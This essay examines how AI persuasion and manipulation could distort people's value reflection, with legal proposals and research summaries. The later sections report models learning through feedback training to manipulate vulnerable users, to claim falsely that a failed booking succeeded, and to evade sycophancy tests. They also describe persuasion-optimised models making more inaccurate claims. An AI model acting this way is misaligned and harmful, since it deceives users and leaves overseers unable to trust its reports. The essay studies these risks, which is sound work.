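# Protecting human value reflection from AI manipulation and persuasion

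## What value reflection is and how AI could distort it

Value reflection is thinking, alone or with others, about what one should value, with the possibility of changing one's mind. Most of it happens outside philosophy, when someone wonders whether they work too much, what they owe an ageing parent, or whether to go on eating meat. People now do part of this thinking in conversation with AI systems. A chatbot can give them facts and arguments they would not have found otherwise. It can also shift their values in a direction that someone else chose, or that nobody chose. Researchers disagree about how large that danger is and what, if anything, should be done to prevent it.

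### A person thinking about animals

A woman who has eaten meat all her life might visit a pig farm and start to wonder what she owes to animals. Part of her question is factual, such as how pigs live and whether fish feel pain. Part is about consistency, since she would never hurt a dog and can't quite say why a pig is different. And part is about what matters to her, and how much. She reads, argues with her brother, and cooks without meat for a month. Six months later, she may be a vegetarian, buy meat from better farms, or have decided that her old view was fine. Any of these could be the result of good reflection, depending on how she got there.

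Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. In her case these might be a taste for bacon, a grocery budget, seeing herself as a decent person, and a belief that cruelty is wrong. The layers can conflict, and much of reflection is using one to correct another. Kanwal and Tran also draw on decades of research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. So she has no set of values free from outside influence to protect. Her brother, the farm and the cookbook all shaped the outcome, so protecting her reflection can't mean protecting her from influence.

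The idea also does not depend on there being moral facts for her to discover. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) suggests that people sceptical of moral facts can replace talk of the correct view with talk of the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. Believers and sceptics can both worry about reflection going wrong.

Two more terms are needed, and for now rough versions will do. Persuasion is any deliberate attempt to change what someone believes, values or does through communication. Her brother does it every Sunday. Manipulation is influence that gets its effect by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as a harmful subset of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. An AI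 that shows her how pigs live, along with the best replies farmers have, is persuading her. An AI that has picked up on her loneliness and keeps hinting that the sort of people she'd like as friends don't eat meat is manipulating her. (Plenty of cases fall in between, and the exact definition is disputed.)

The example is plausible. Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, found weaker commitment to eating meat among 101 people after one short chat with ChatGPT-4o. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of 53 people, found shifts in moral judgment that were still present two weeks later.

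### Why alignment does not settle the matter

Much work on AI safety aims at aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what the people it answers to intend. Suppose this work succeeds, and the woman has an aligned AI advisor, a system she consults about what to believe, choose or value. It would have no hidden aims, which would be a great improvement on a treacherous advisor, but her intentions may change during the conversations.

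Imagine that the developer scores the advisor by how satisfied she is after six months. In one version, the advisor helps her work through the question, and she ends up eating less meat, feeling somewhat uneasy, and rating her satisfaction 6 out of 10. In another, it reassures her whenever she has a doubt, until the doubts fade and she reports a 9. Reassurance served her better by the values she holds at the end, and she would sincerely say so, but it failed her by the values she held at the start, when she wanted an honest answer. Scoring by her starting values would also create a bad incentive, because the advisor would then do best by steering her away from any argument that might change her mind, including good ones.

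*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem. In a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a learning agent, the agent chooses actions step by step and collects reward according to a fixed rule. In the paper's version, the rule represents a person's preferences, which can change over time, including through the agent's own actions. Training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they may not want. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system far too cautious, which suggests there may be no straightforward fix.

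The advisor could aim at what she would want if she were better informed. This works if she changes her mind because she learns something about pigs. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that people's values also change through drift, decision, or taking up a new way of life, and that the later preferences are then no more informed than the earlier ones. If she becomes a vegetarian the way some people enter a religion, no amount of information can settle which version of her the advisor should help.

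All of this assumes that the AI answers to her, but it may answer to a meat producers' association, an animal rights group, or a government. Such a client may want to change her values, and an AI that does exactly what the client wants is still aligned.

### Wei Dai's two problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI safety for many years, warned in 2018 that aligned AIs could corrupt human values without anyone meaning them to, and that people or unaligned AIs could use AI to corrupt other people's values on purpose. He called both dangers neglected.

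Dai used an analogy with machine learning to argue that AI could corrupt human values unintentionally. An image classifier that works well on photographs like those in its training data can fail badly on unfamiliar ones, and an attacker can craft images that fool it. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. Aligned AIs could give people power, or put them in strange situations, faster than their moral development could keep up. They could invent temptations far stronger than today's video games. While sincerely trying to find out what a person most wants, they could in effect be searching for inputs that make that person's judgment fail. They could also produce, at the person's own request, moral arguments that are wrong and extremely persuasive. This could happen to the woman if she asks for the strongest argument about eating animals. If the AI looks through thousands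 and keeps the one most likely to move her, she will get a moving argument that may not be sound.

Dai thought that deliberately corrupting someone's values is easier than defending against it. An attacker can easily check whether the target has accepted the new values or begun to act in the attacker's favour, so it is easy to train an AI to bring this about. A defender needs a way to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify one. Cutting off all outside contact would work as a defence, but it would severely hinder one's own moral development.

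Dai also claimed that those with simple values, whether AIs or people who take their own values to be simple, have an advantage in such a contest over people whose values are complex and who are morally uncertain. Dai gave little argument for this, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. Someone with a simple creed knows exactly what to push others towards and can treat every opposing argument as an attack, while someone who is unsure has no such target and has to keep listening in case the next argument should change their mind. The openness that makes reflection possible also makes them easier to manipulate. If Dai is right, AI persuasion would tend to favor people who have stopped reflecting.

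Dai received mixed replies. One critic objected that humans are much smarter than the systems that fail in these ways, that there are many of us and we keep one another in check, and that nobody can easily tell what another person values. Another thought that people should often be able to notice through explicit reasoning when a quick moral reaction has gone wrong. Dai granted that such safety mechanisms may work well enough against other humans most of the time, citing Nazism and cults as failures, but doubted that they would hold against much stronger optimisation. Neither side offered evidence about AI at the time. The objection that values are hard to observe seems the strongest, though it weakens if the attacker only wants a vote or a purchase, which is easy to observe. Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, still includes both intentional and unintentional manipulation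 of humans by AI.

### When a whole society reflects badly

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, extended the argument from individuals to societies in 2021, drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. Barnes suspected that the bigger danger from persuasive technology lay in a world that had solved alignment in some narrow sense but was not yet "philosophically competent" enough to keep persuasion from damaging its reflection. It is much easier to train a system to persuade than to explain correctly, because any rater can report having been persuaded, while only an expert can check the explanation. (One reply to Barnes added that the gap is probably widest in philosophy, where even the experts lack an agreed test.) At present ideologies spread imperfectly, because children drop their parents' beliefs and facts contradict false ideas. Highly persuasive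 AI could remove much of this resistance, and then the ideologies most focused on recruiting would gain most. People who feared manipulation would keep themselves and their children away from anything unfamiliar. Barnes thought this could end in isolated camps that could no longer reason together, or in stable authoritarian rule.

Barnes estimated that the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that from more standard alignment failures, while noting that the two overlap. Barnes thought that people had probably overstated the effects of social media, and that evolution should have made humans hard to sway in brief contact with strangers they don't trust.

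Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a shorter argument that doesn't depend on any particular technology. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that people will eventually converge on the right moral view and act on it. They argue that even if people would converge under good conditions, "blockers" could keep society from ever reaching those conditions. One blocker is wrong beliefs about non-moral matters that spread better than the right ones. Some ideas might be so catchy that considering them is nearly enough to adopt them, and they might also discourage any further change. In his summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill writes, "False but memetically powerful ideas might become dominant."

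This blocker works through factual beliefs. If the woman comes to believe that pigs feel nothing, she can reason faultlessly from there and still reach the wrong conclusion. A person's values can also change while their factual beliefs stay the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who knows that a local forest is ecologically important, but a conversation with an AI presses them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above it.

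*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), a December essay for Forethought's newsletter, covers both kinds of damage. Very strong persuasion could lead people to believe false things, and it could entrench preferences that a better process of reflection would not have produced. Entrenchment is worse than a mere change of mind. If an AI talks the woman out of her doubts this year, her brother may revive them next year, unless the AI has also taught her to treat such doubts as sentimental weakness. Linch counts appeals to emotion and identity as persuasion, and even flattery that a system picked up in training. Linch ranks very strong persuasion among the most important AI capabilities to worry about, well above where Barnes put it.

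Both the blockers argument and Linch's depend on some notion of better and worse reflection, which is a weak point. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people may differ over how much weight to give their first intuitions, which arguments should count as persuasive, and how far from their starting point they are willing to go. Keeping reflection free of manipulation would also not make people reflect, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today have little interest in what an idealised version of themselves would think.

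### Four routes of influence

The most familiar danger is a deliberate campaign, in which a government, party or movement picks the values it wants people to hold and uses AI to spread them. The AI can persuade people in conversation, and *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that frontier models did this better than skilled people. A campaign can also stop AI from expressing certain views. In 2017 the operators of two Chinese chatbots, XiaoBing and BabyQ, took them down and altered them so that they would stop criticising the Communist Party. Cheaper censorship could matter as much as better arguments, and it doesn't require superhuman persuasion, meaning an ability to influence people that clearly exceeds that of the best human persuaders.

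Commercial incentives can change people's values even when no one cares what those values are. A company that earns money from attention wants its users to come back. Barnes described how Replika, a companion chatbot, kept people talking by making them feel guilty and by misleading them about its ability to learn and grow. An advisor under that pressure might mention pigs only if the subject kept her in the conversation, and then it might keep bringing them up.

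Training can also distort value reflection without anyone intending it. Developers commonly tune models on human ratings, and raters like agreement. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The study mostly measured this potential rather than actual harm, and severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, so training on approval could make the problem worse. Models also pick up views from the text they are trained on. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that language models often went along with statements about using pigs, cows and chickens,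 and rationalised harm to them, but almost always refused to do the same for cats, dogs and dolphins. This bias could affect the answer the woman gets when she asks a chatbot why a pig is different from a dog.

Dependence on one advisor makes each of these stronger. Barnes noted that friends and partners probably sway people far more than any advertisement, and that persuasion today is limited by the supply of personal attention, which AI makes plentiful. Someone whose assistant has been right about train times and tax forms for two years comes to trust it on questions where she can't check the answer. If it also summarises her news, she may never meet the objection that would have changed her mind. At the extreme, Sharma and colleagues found users who called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. The researchers regard deference as harmful when the resulting judgments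 are no longer the person's own, but not in itself, since children rightly defer to parents.

People who take these dangers seriously disagree about how to protect against them. Some would create an epistemic right, a legal claim not to be manipulated that the woman could hold against companies and governments. Others would forbid developers to train an AI with a belief-change objective, a goal that rewards it for moving people's beliefs or values in a chosen direction. A milder proposal would require AI advisors to disclose whom they serve. Another would let AI influence her values only in ways she had specified and consented to in advance. Some would keep certain discussions and decisions free of AI altogether, while others think the best protection is better AI, which could help her spot a bad argument or find an objection she has missed. And some oppose restrictions because rules against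 persuasion could also keep her from hearing arguments that would have improved her view.

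## The case for a right not to be manipulated

A right not to be manipulated would give the woman who is thinking about meat her own claim against the company that runs her AI advisor. The obvious alternative is a product standard, like those for ovens and car seats. A regulator might require that manipulative tactics appear in no more than one in ten thousand conversations. A company could meet that standard and still use those tactics on her, and nobody would owe her anything.

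People who want a right think her interest is too basic for this. She needs values of her own to make use of any other freedom, whether to vote, marry or join a church. René Cassin, the French delegate in the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, called freedom of thought "the origin of all other rights", as Ahmed Shaheed recounts in *Freedom of thought* (2021), a report he wrote as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people with very different moral theories can agree here. In Sunstein's *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), followers of Kant object to manipulation because, like lying, it takes away a person's agency and insults their dignity. Those who care about welfare object because it replaces the choices of someone who probably knows their own life best with the choices of outsiders who don't. (The welfare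 argument gets weaker as AI advisors improve, since an assistant that has processed two years of her messages may have a good deal of information about her life. The Kantian argument doesn't.)

The harm from manipulation is also hard to price. A court can add up the cost of a kitchen burned down by an oven, but someone whose advisor has flattered her out of her doubts has lost no money and may be delighted with the result. In Judicature's *The Battle for Your Brain* (2024), an interview with the law professor Nita Farahany, the former federal judge Paul Grimm concedes that the law has done poorly at valuing intangible losses. A company that never has to pay for a harm has little reason to avoid it, so supporters of a right would forbid manipulation outright.

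An individual chatbot user also cannot bargain with the company. Farahany notes that most companies selling neurotechnology, meaning devices with sensors that pick up brain activity, tell buyers that using the product counts as agreeing to the terms. A chatbot user has no more leverage than those buyers. If she had a right not to be manipulated, the company would first have to ask her permission.

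### Information, minds and transactions

The philosopher Lani Watson defines an epistemic right as a right concerning information, knowledge, understanding or truth. In *Systematic epistemic rights violations in the media*, Watson (2018) uses a blood test to explain the parts of such a right. A patient tested for diabetes is free to know the result and has a claim to it, so the doctor must tell him and must not mislead him. He can waive the claim if he would rather not know, but the doctor cannot cancel it. Individuals, companies, institutions and governments can all owe duties of this kind. Breaking such a duty violates the right only if there is no good justification, so a doctor who misleads a patient to prevent a greater harm infringes his right without violating it.

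Watson's example in *With the intent to defraud or mislead* (2021) is the marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. Purdue Pharma had its salespeople tell doctors that the risk of addiction was below one percent, when it was much higher. The company promised twelve hours of relief per dose, but never published a study in Puerto Rico in which about half the patients needed another dose sooner. Doctors could reasonably take Purdue for an authority on its own drug, and patients could reasonably believe their doctors. Watson calls this an abuse of perceived epistemic authority. This part of the account fits AI advisors best, since the woman trusts her AI advisor about pigs partly because it has been right about tax forms.

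Watson's proposed remedies are regulation, legislation and, for the news media, better training of journalists. The new right may add little protection against outright lies. In 2007, a Purdue affiliate and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misbranding under existing American law and faced fines of $634 million. The right also covers manipulation unevenly. An advisor violates the woman's epistemic rights if it leaves out the best replies from farmers, because it withholds information she needs. But it apparently doesn't violate them if it plays on her loneliness while telling her only accurate and balanced things about pigs. Watson holds that a doctor who gives accurate information exercises her authority without abusing it.

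Farahany's version is cognitive liberty, which she defines as a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. The Harvard Gazette's *We should be fighting for our cognitive liberty, says ethics expert* (2023) credits the term to the neuroethicist Wrye Sententia and the lawyer Richard Glen Boire. The right lets people learn about their own minds and change them, whether by drinking a glass of wine or going to law school, without interference from others. Everyone holds it, and states owe duties under it because Farahany wants to build it from two existing human rights, privacy and freedom of thought. Companies would have duties under national laws, and would breach them by manipulating people or by using brain data without explicit consent for each use. In Judicature, she asks for legal liability combined with tax incentives, because a firm that depends on selling attention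 won't stop voluntarily.

The freedom to change one's own mind limits what the law may forbid. If a woman asks an AI to help her lose her taste for bacon, cognitive liberty protects her request, and a blanket ban on AI that changes people's values would interfere with it.

Sunstein distinguishes a moral right not to be manipulated from a legal one. The moral right is broad, and according to *Manipulation As Theft* it binds officials and regulators as well as private institutions. But lying and cruelty are not in themselves illegal, so not every moral wrong needs a law against it. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), Sunstein warns that a general legal right could be vague and forbid too much. He would start with the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time, which he regards as a form of theft. The duty would fall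 on the seller, and in an interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), he suggests letting the customer out of the deal as a remedy.

Courts could probably enforce this, but it would do little for value reflection, because the woman can't cancel a value the way she would cancel a subscription. It might cover guilt-tripping by a companion app like Replika, since that takes up people's time.

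### Freedom of thought in human rights law

International law already contains a right that seems broad enough to cover manipulation. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the states that have joined it, and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights both protect freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Under the Covenant, governments can limit speech and religious practice to protect such things as public safety or the rights of others, but they can never interfere with what people think, even in an emergency.

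One reason to make the right absolute is that a thought endangers nobody while it stays in someone's head. For most of history, governments also gave up little by promising an absolute right, because they had no way to reach people's thoughts. In 1942 Justice Murphy of the US Supreme Court wrote that even the most tyrannical government is "powerless to control the inward workings of the mind". Inyoung Cheong quotes the line in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (2024) and argues that it no longer holds for people who think out loud to a chatbot.

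The old confidence may also help explain why there is so little case law. More than a hundred national constitutions recognise freedom of thought. Yet Shaheed found that the Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the Covenant, had never, with one possible exception, considered the right when people claimed it had been violated. In two cases the Committee found a breach of free expression and saw no need to consider freedom of thought as well. The European Court of Human Rights has also avoided the right. The drafters did not define "thought", so a court hearing such a case would first have to decide what the right protects.

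Shaheed's report was the first comprehensive attempt within the UN system to set out what the right to freedom of thought covers. He describes four possible elements: people need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may alter their thoughts in impermissible ways, and states should create conditions in which people can think freely. Impermissible alteration could mean coercion, direct changes to the brain, or manipulation. Ordinary persuasion does not count, and the Covenant's drafters said that "coercion" should not be read to include moral or intellectual persuasion.

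The report suggests distinguishing manipulation from persuasion case by case, using factors that include consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. If an advisor played on the woman's loneliness, a court would ask whether she had agreed to this sort of influence, whether a reasonable person would be aware of it, whether the company was using its stronger position to promote one view and exclude others, and whether she was harmed. Commentators disagree about the role of harm. Some think that it only makes a violation worse, and that influence which undermines rational decision-making can violate the right even when the outcome is good. This view suits value reflection, since the woman could object to how she was led to eat less meat even if the change only benefited her and the pigs.

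The report that lists these factors is not legally binding. The Covenant places duties on states, so it would apply to an AI company mainly through a government's duty to protect people from others. But one national court has come close to applying the idea. Spain's Constitutional Court ruled that political microtargeting, which uses personal data to tailor messages to individuals, threatened the "ideological freedom" protected by the country's constitution. According to Shaheed, the court implicitly agreed with Spain's Ombudsman that the practice could manipulate political opinions.

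### Brain data in Chile

A case in Chile has tested whether people can use a right of this kind in court. In 2021 the country amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the data devices collect from it. A former senator who had helped bring about the change then bought a consumer headset from Emotiv, which gave him standing to argue that the company was violating his mental privacy by storing his brain data. The Supreme Court agreed with him in 2023. According to Farahany in Judicature, the court found that Emotiv lacked the necessary certifications, had not assessed the device's impact on his mental privacy, and needed his explicit consent to use his brain data for scientific or other purposes.

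The Emotiv case shows that courts can enforce a right over the mind against a private company. But the complaint was about stored data, and the senator did not have to show that Emotiv had changed what he thought or valued. He also knew what to look for because he had worked on the law himself. Two of the three findings, on certification and impact assessment, look much like breaches of a product standard. A right and a standard can evidently work together, with the constitution providing the reason for the standard and a way to sue over it.

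Other legal changes have addressed specific practices. The EU's Digital Services Act led TikTok and Meta to let users opt out of some recommendation algorithms, which Farahany counts as a gain for cognitive liberty. In October 2025, Sunstein said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that no legal system yet had a right not to be manipulated, though he saw the beginnings of one in Europe and the United States.

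### How broad the right can be

An absolute right allows no exceptions, so it has to be narrow, as Farahany accepts. In her scheme, freedom of thought is absolute but covers only what someone is literally thinking or seeing in their mind, while mental privacy is broader and has to be balanced against society's interests. Shaheed reports that she also distinguishes thoughts, which have rich content, from emotions, inclinations and preferences. That distinction could leave most value reflection outside the absolute right. If an AI makes the woman care less about pigs without changing her beliefs about them, it might not violate that right. Other scholars reply that emotions are integral to thinking. But an absolute right that covered emotions might forbid a government to nudge people towards organ donation.

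A broader right must sometimes give way, above all to free speech. Farahany says that one person's cognitive liberty doesn't trade off against another's. This seems to overlook the woman's brother, who wants to change her mind and has a right to try. When asked which tweets people should newly be able to sue over, Sunstein said he would not go far beyond existing categories such as libel, fraud and criminal solicitation.

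Some of the people Shaheed consulted warned of another danger, that governments could use a duty to create good conditions for free thought as an excuse to control the media or run re-education campaigns. The Chinese government has reportedly promoted its camps in Xinjiang as a way to "wash brains" of religious extremism. Officials who run such camps could say they were freeing people from manipulation.

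Defenders answer that a right can start out vague and become precise through use. Sunstein compares manipulation today with privacy at the start of the twentieth century, when the idea was new and lawyers had not yet worked out its specific forms. Starting with clear abuses would also give governments less room to misuse the right. The comparison with privacy is reasonable, but privacy law had decades to develop, and AI systems change much faster.

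### Influence nobody notices

Enforcing a right usually depends on someone complaining, and people can't complain about influence they haven't noticed. Cheong defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. The definition doesn't require intent, because biased training data or a design choice can have the same effect unintentionally. It covers cases that older definitions miss, but it may be too broad, since hardly anyone is fully aware of what shapes their views. In an experiment Cheong describes, more than 1,500 people wrote about social media, some with suggestions from an AI writing assistant that was biased for or against it. The suggestions changed both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. A student whose opinion shifted this way while writing an essay would have little reason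 to suspect the software.

Even a user who suspected manipulation would struggle to prove it. Farahany recalls the lawsuits against tobacco companies, which held much of the evidence themselves, and she expects trade secrets to cause long delays. Courts with full access to a company's data would still have to decide which influence is permissible, and advertisers have always tried to influence people.

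She replies that individuals should not carry this burden. Regulators can demand certification, impact assessments and access to data before anybody complains. Shaheed's question on concealment is about what a reasonable person would be aware of, so an inspector could apply it to a product's design without finding a victim. In Spain the Ombudsman, a public official, warned about microtargeting, and the argument did not depend on any voter having felt manipulated. Cheong proposes review boards for AI, modelled on those that vet university research on human subjects, and professional ethics rules like those for doctors and lawyers. Both would draw on what insiders know, which helps when outsiders can't see the manipulation, but insiders may keep quiet if their pay depends on it.

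If regulators do most of the enforcement, as they do under the EU's ban on certain manipulative AI practices, the right begins to look like a product standard after all. But it would still stop regulators from accepting some rate of manipulation in exchange for a cheaper or more popular product. And if an audit or a leak showed what her advisor had been doing, the woman could sue the company herself, even if the regulator had dropped the matter.

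## The case for banning AI trained to change beliefs

To enforce a right not to be manipulated, someone has to judge whether the influence in a conversation was permissible. A ban on belief-change objectives would avoid much of this by regulating what developers optimise an AI for. The woman's talks with her advisor may run to thousands of messages, and reasonable judges could disagree about many of them. But the company's choice of what to reward during training left records, such as the code that computes the reward, the instructions to human raters and the training data. If the company had rewarded the advisor for making people more comfortable with eating meat, an inspector could find out without reading any of her messages. Regulators who ban commissions for financial advisers rely on the same idea, since it is easier to check how an adviser is paid than to judge each piece of advice.

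The researcher Lukas Finnveden was unsure what legislation against bad persuasion should look like, but sketched a more modest law in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024). It would first target content that an AI produces in real time and a political campaign pays for. The law could require such an AI to cite sources for all its claims, or to take consistent positions with different users. Finnveden thought it was plausibly a good thing if this made engaging campaign chatbots hard to build. The law could also restrict or ban paying another organisation to change its chatbot's output, so that meat producers couldn't pay to have the woman's advisor criticise farms less. Finnveden suggested experiments to measure how much harder such rules make it to instil false beliefs, and how much less useful they make the AI for honest purposes.

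The citation and consistency requirements govern what the AI produces. The limit on payments comes closer to a ban on objectives, because it restricts who may set the AI's aims and because inspectors can read the contracts. A full ban would forbid training an AI to change beliefs, no matter who pays for it.

### From a change of mind to a reward

A developer who wants a model to make people more accepting of meat could train it on volunteers' ratings. Volunteers rate their agreement with "it is fine to eat meat" from 0 to 100, talk to the model, and rate it again. The reward is the increase in agreement, so a conversation that moves someone from 40 to 52 earns 12. Training makes replies like the ones in that conversation more likely and replies that left people unmoved less likely, until the model mostly produces the kinds that raised ratings. The reward is the same whether the person heard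 a good argument, a false statistic or a hint that her friends find vegetarians tiresome, so the model can learn to manipulate people without the developer asking for it or knowing about it.

Collecting ratings from people is slow, so the developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply will change someone's beliefs. The developer can also use the reward model without retraining the chatbot. At each turn, the chatbot drafts a dozen replies and the reward model picks the one with the largest predicted change.

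*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, 2025) tested both this selection method and ordinary fine-tuning. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned side on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effects, given in percentage points, are average shifts on a scale from 0 to 100 compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

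"The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" tested a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of belief, by having it choose each reply from at least 12 drafts. This added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 for open-source models, but only about 0.6 points to 9.8 for the big companies' own models, perhaps because their drafts were more alike. Fine-tuning open-source models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues produced no significant gain. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence helped about as much as the reward model did. Models given that instruction moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

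The gains came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, 81 percent of the models' checkable claims were rated accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 percent. For the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy dropped slightly and its persuasiveness did not rise. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of good ones.

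Optimising for belief change made the models less truthful even when nobody had asked them to lie, which supports the case for a ban. But the results also make a ban harder to write. A one-sentence instruction had as much effect as a reward model built from tens of thousands of conversations, so a law that covered only training would miss a good part of the effect. The law would also have to cover instructions and the selection of replies. Covering instructions is difficult because the most effective one was to give people facts, which good teachers also do.

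Given these results, Finnveden's citation rule for campaign chatbots would probably make a difference, because a campaign would have to support or drop its inaccurate claims, although it might persuade nearly as well without them. The consistency rule would stop a campaign from promising opposite things to farmers and vegetarians, but it would do little to reduce persuasion overall if personalisation adds so little.

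The largest difference in persuasiveness that Hackenburg and colleagues found between otherwise similar models was between two versions of GPT-4o, which they had not trained themselves. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two are thought to be the same size and to differ only in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining. Outsiders can't see what that training rewarded, and it may not have been persuasion.

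### Training on approval

A chatbot trained on people's ratings can get a better rating by changing the person who gives it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small open model that already had safety training and retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from other models playing the users.

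In one setting, the user was wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers had arranged that users who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, a set-up they concede was unrealistic. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and many more users went ahead. Changing users' minds raised its ratings, though it was never directly rewarded for doing so. In a setting modelled on therapy, the model learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drug use or violence. When only 2 percent of users would reward this, it learned to recognise them and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) then showed no difference from the original model.

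The remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having another AI filter out harmful conversations helped more, but not reliably. In a third setting, users asked the model to book a trip and the booking tool failed, and the model learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded. When it was trained with the filter, it stopped making this claim but began talking users out of the trip. This is arguably worse for value reflection, because users would eventually discover a missing ticket but might never question a new reluctance to travel.

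These were simulated people and a 2024 model, but something similar soon happened in a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company began adding one afterwards.

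This is a problem for the claim that records can show what a system is optimised for. OpenAI had all its training records, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. An outside inspector would have seen a common kind of thumbs-up signal and probably would have allowed it. Records can show that a developer directly rewarded belief change, but they are much less useful for predicting what a model will learn from user approval.

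User ratings in the study by Sharma and colleagues show that the incentive was still there in 2026. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help against flattery that people later regret, but not against reassurance that the woman never comes to regret.

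### Withholding reward for changing the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, 2022) proposed a way to train an AI on a measure like a person's approval without giving it a reason to change that person. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm by acting on it deliberately, and they give a person's political beliefs as a possible example. An AI's reply can earn approval by serving the person as they are, or by changing the person so that they approve of more. A path-specific objective counts only the approval earned through the first of these causal paths.

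Approval U depends on the reply a and the person's views Z. Ordinary training favours the reply with the highest U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is the views the person holds after reading it. Path-specific training favours the reply with the highest U(a, Z(d)), where Z(d) is the views the person would have held after a default reply d. Since Z(d) doesn't depend on the AI's actual reply, path-specific training doesn't reward the AI for changing the person's views.

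Suppose a woman asks her AI advisor whether she should be worried about pigs, and it can give one of two replies. Reply A answers her question without changing her view. Reply B convinces her that such worries are childish, and she then likes the reply a good deal.

| | Approval she gives afterwards | Approval by her original values |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reply B | 0.85 | 0.60 |

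Ordinary training selects reply B because its approval of 0.85 is higher than reply A's 0.70. A path-specific objective that uses her original values as the default selects reply A, because reply B's approval is then only 0.60. The 0.25 difference in reply B's approval comes from having changed her.

The developer can read the 0.85 from its logs. It can't observe the 0.60, because she has already changed her mind by the time she rates reply B. So the developer needs a model of her original values to estimate how she would have rated the reply. If the model wrongly estimates 0.72, training selects reply B after all. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default: freeze a model of the person's preferences at the start, predict how the preferences would have drifted anyway, or simulate how a trustworthy system would have affected them. For anything longer than a single step,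 experiments alone can't settle the answer, so the developer also has to make assumptions.

Their illustration is an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get past. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it has no reason to push and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

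An advisor trained this way also gets no extra reward for shielding the woman's old view from good arguments, as one scored by her starting values would. It can tell her honestly how pigs live, and its reward is the same whether or not she then changes her mind.

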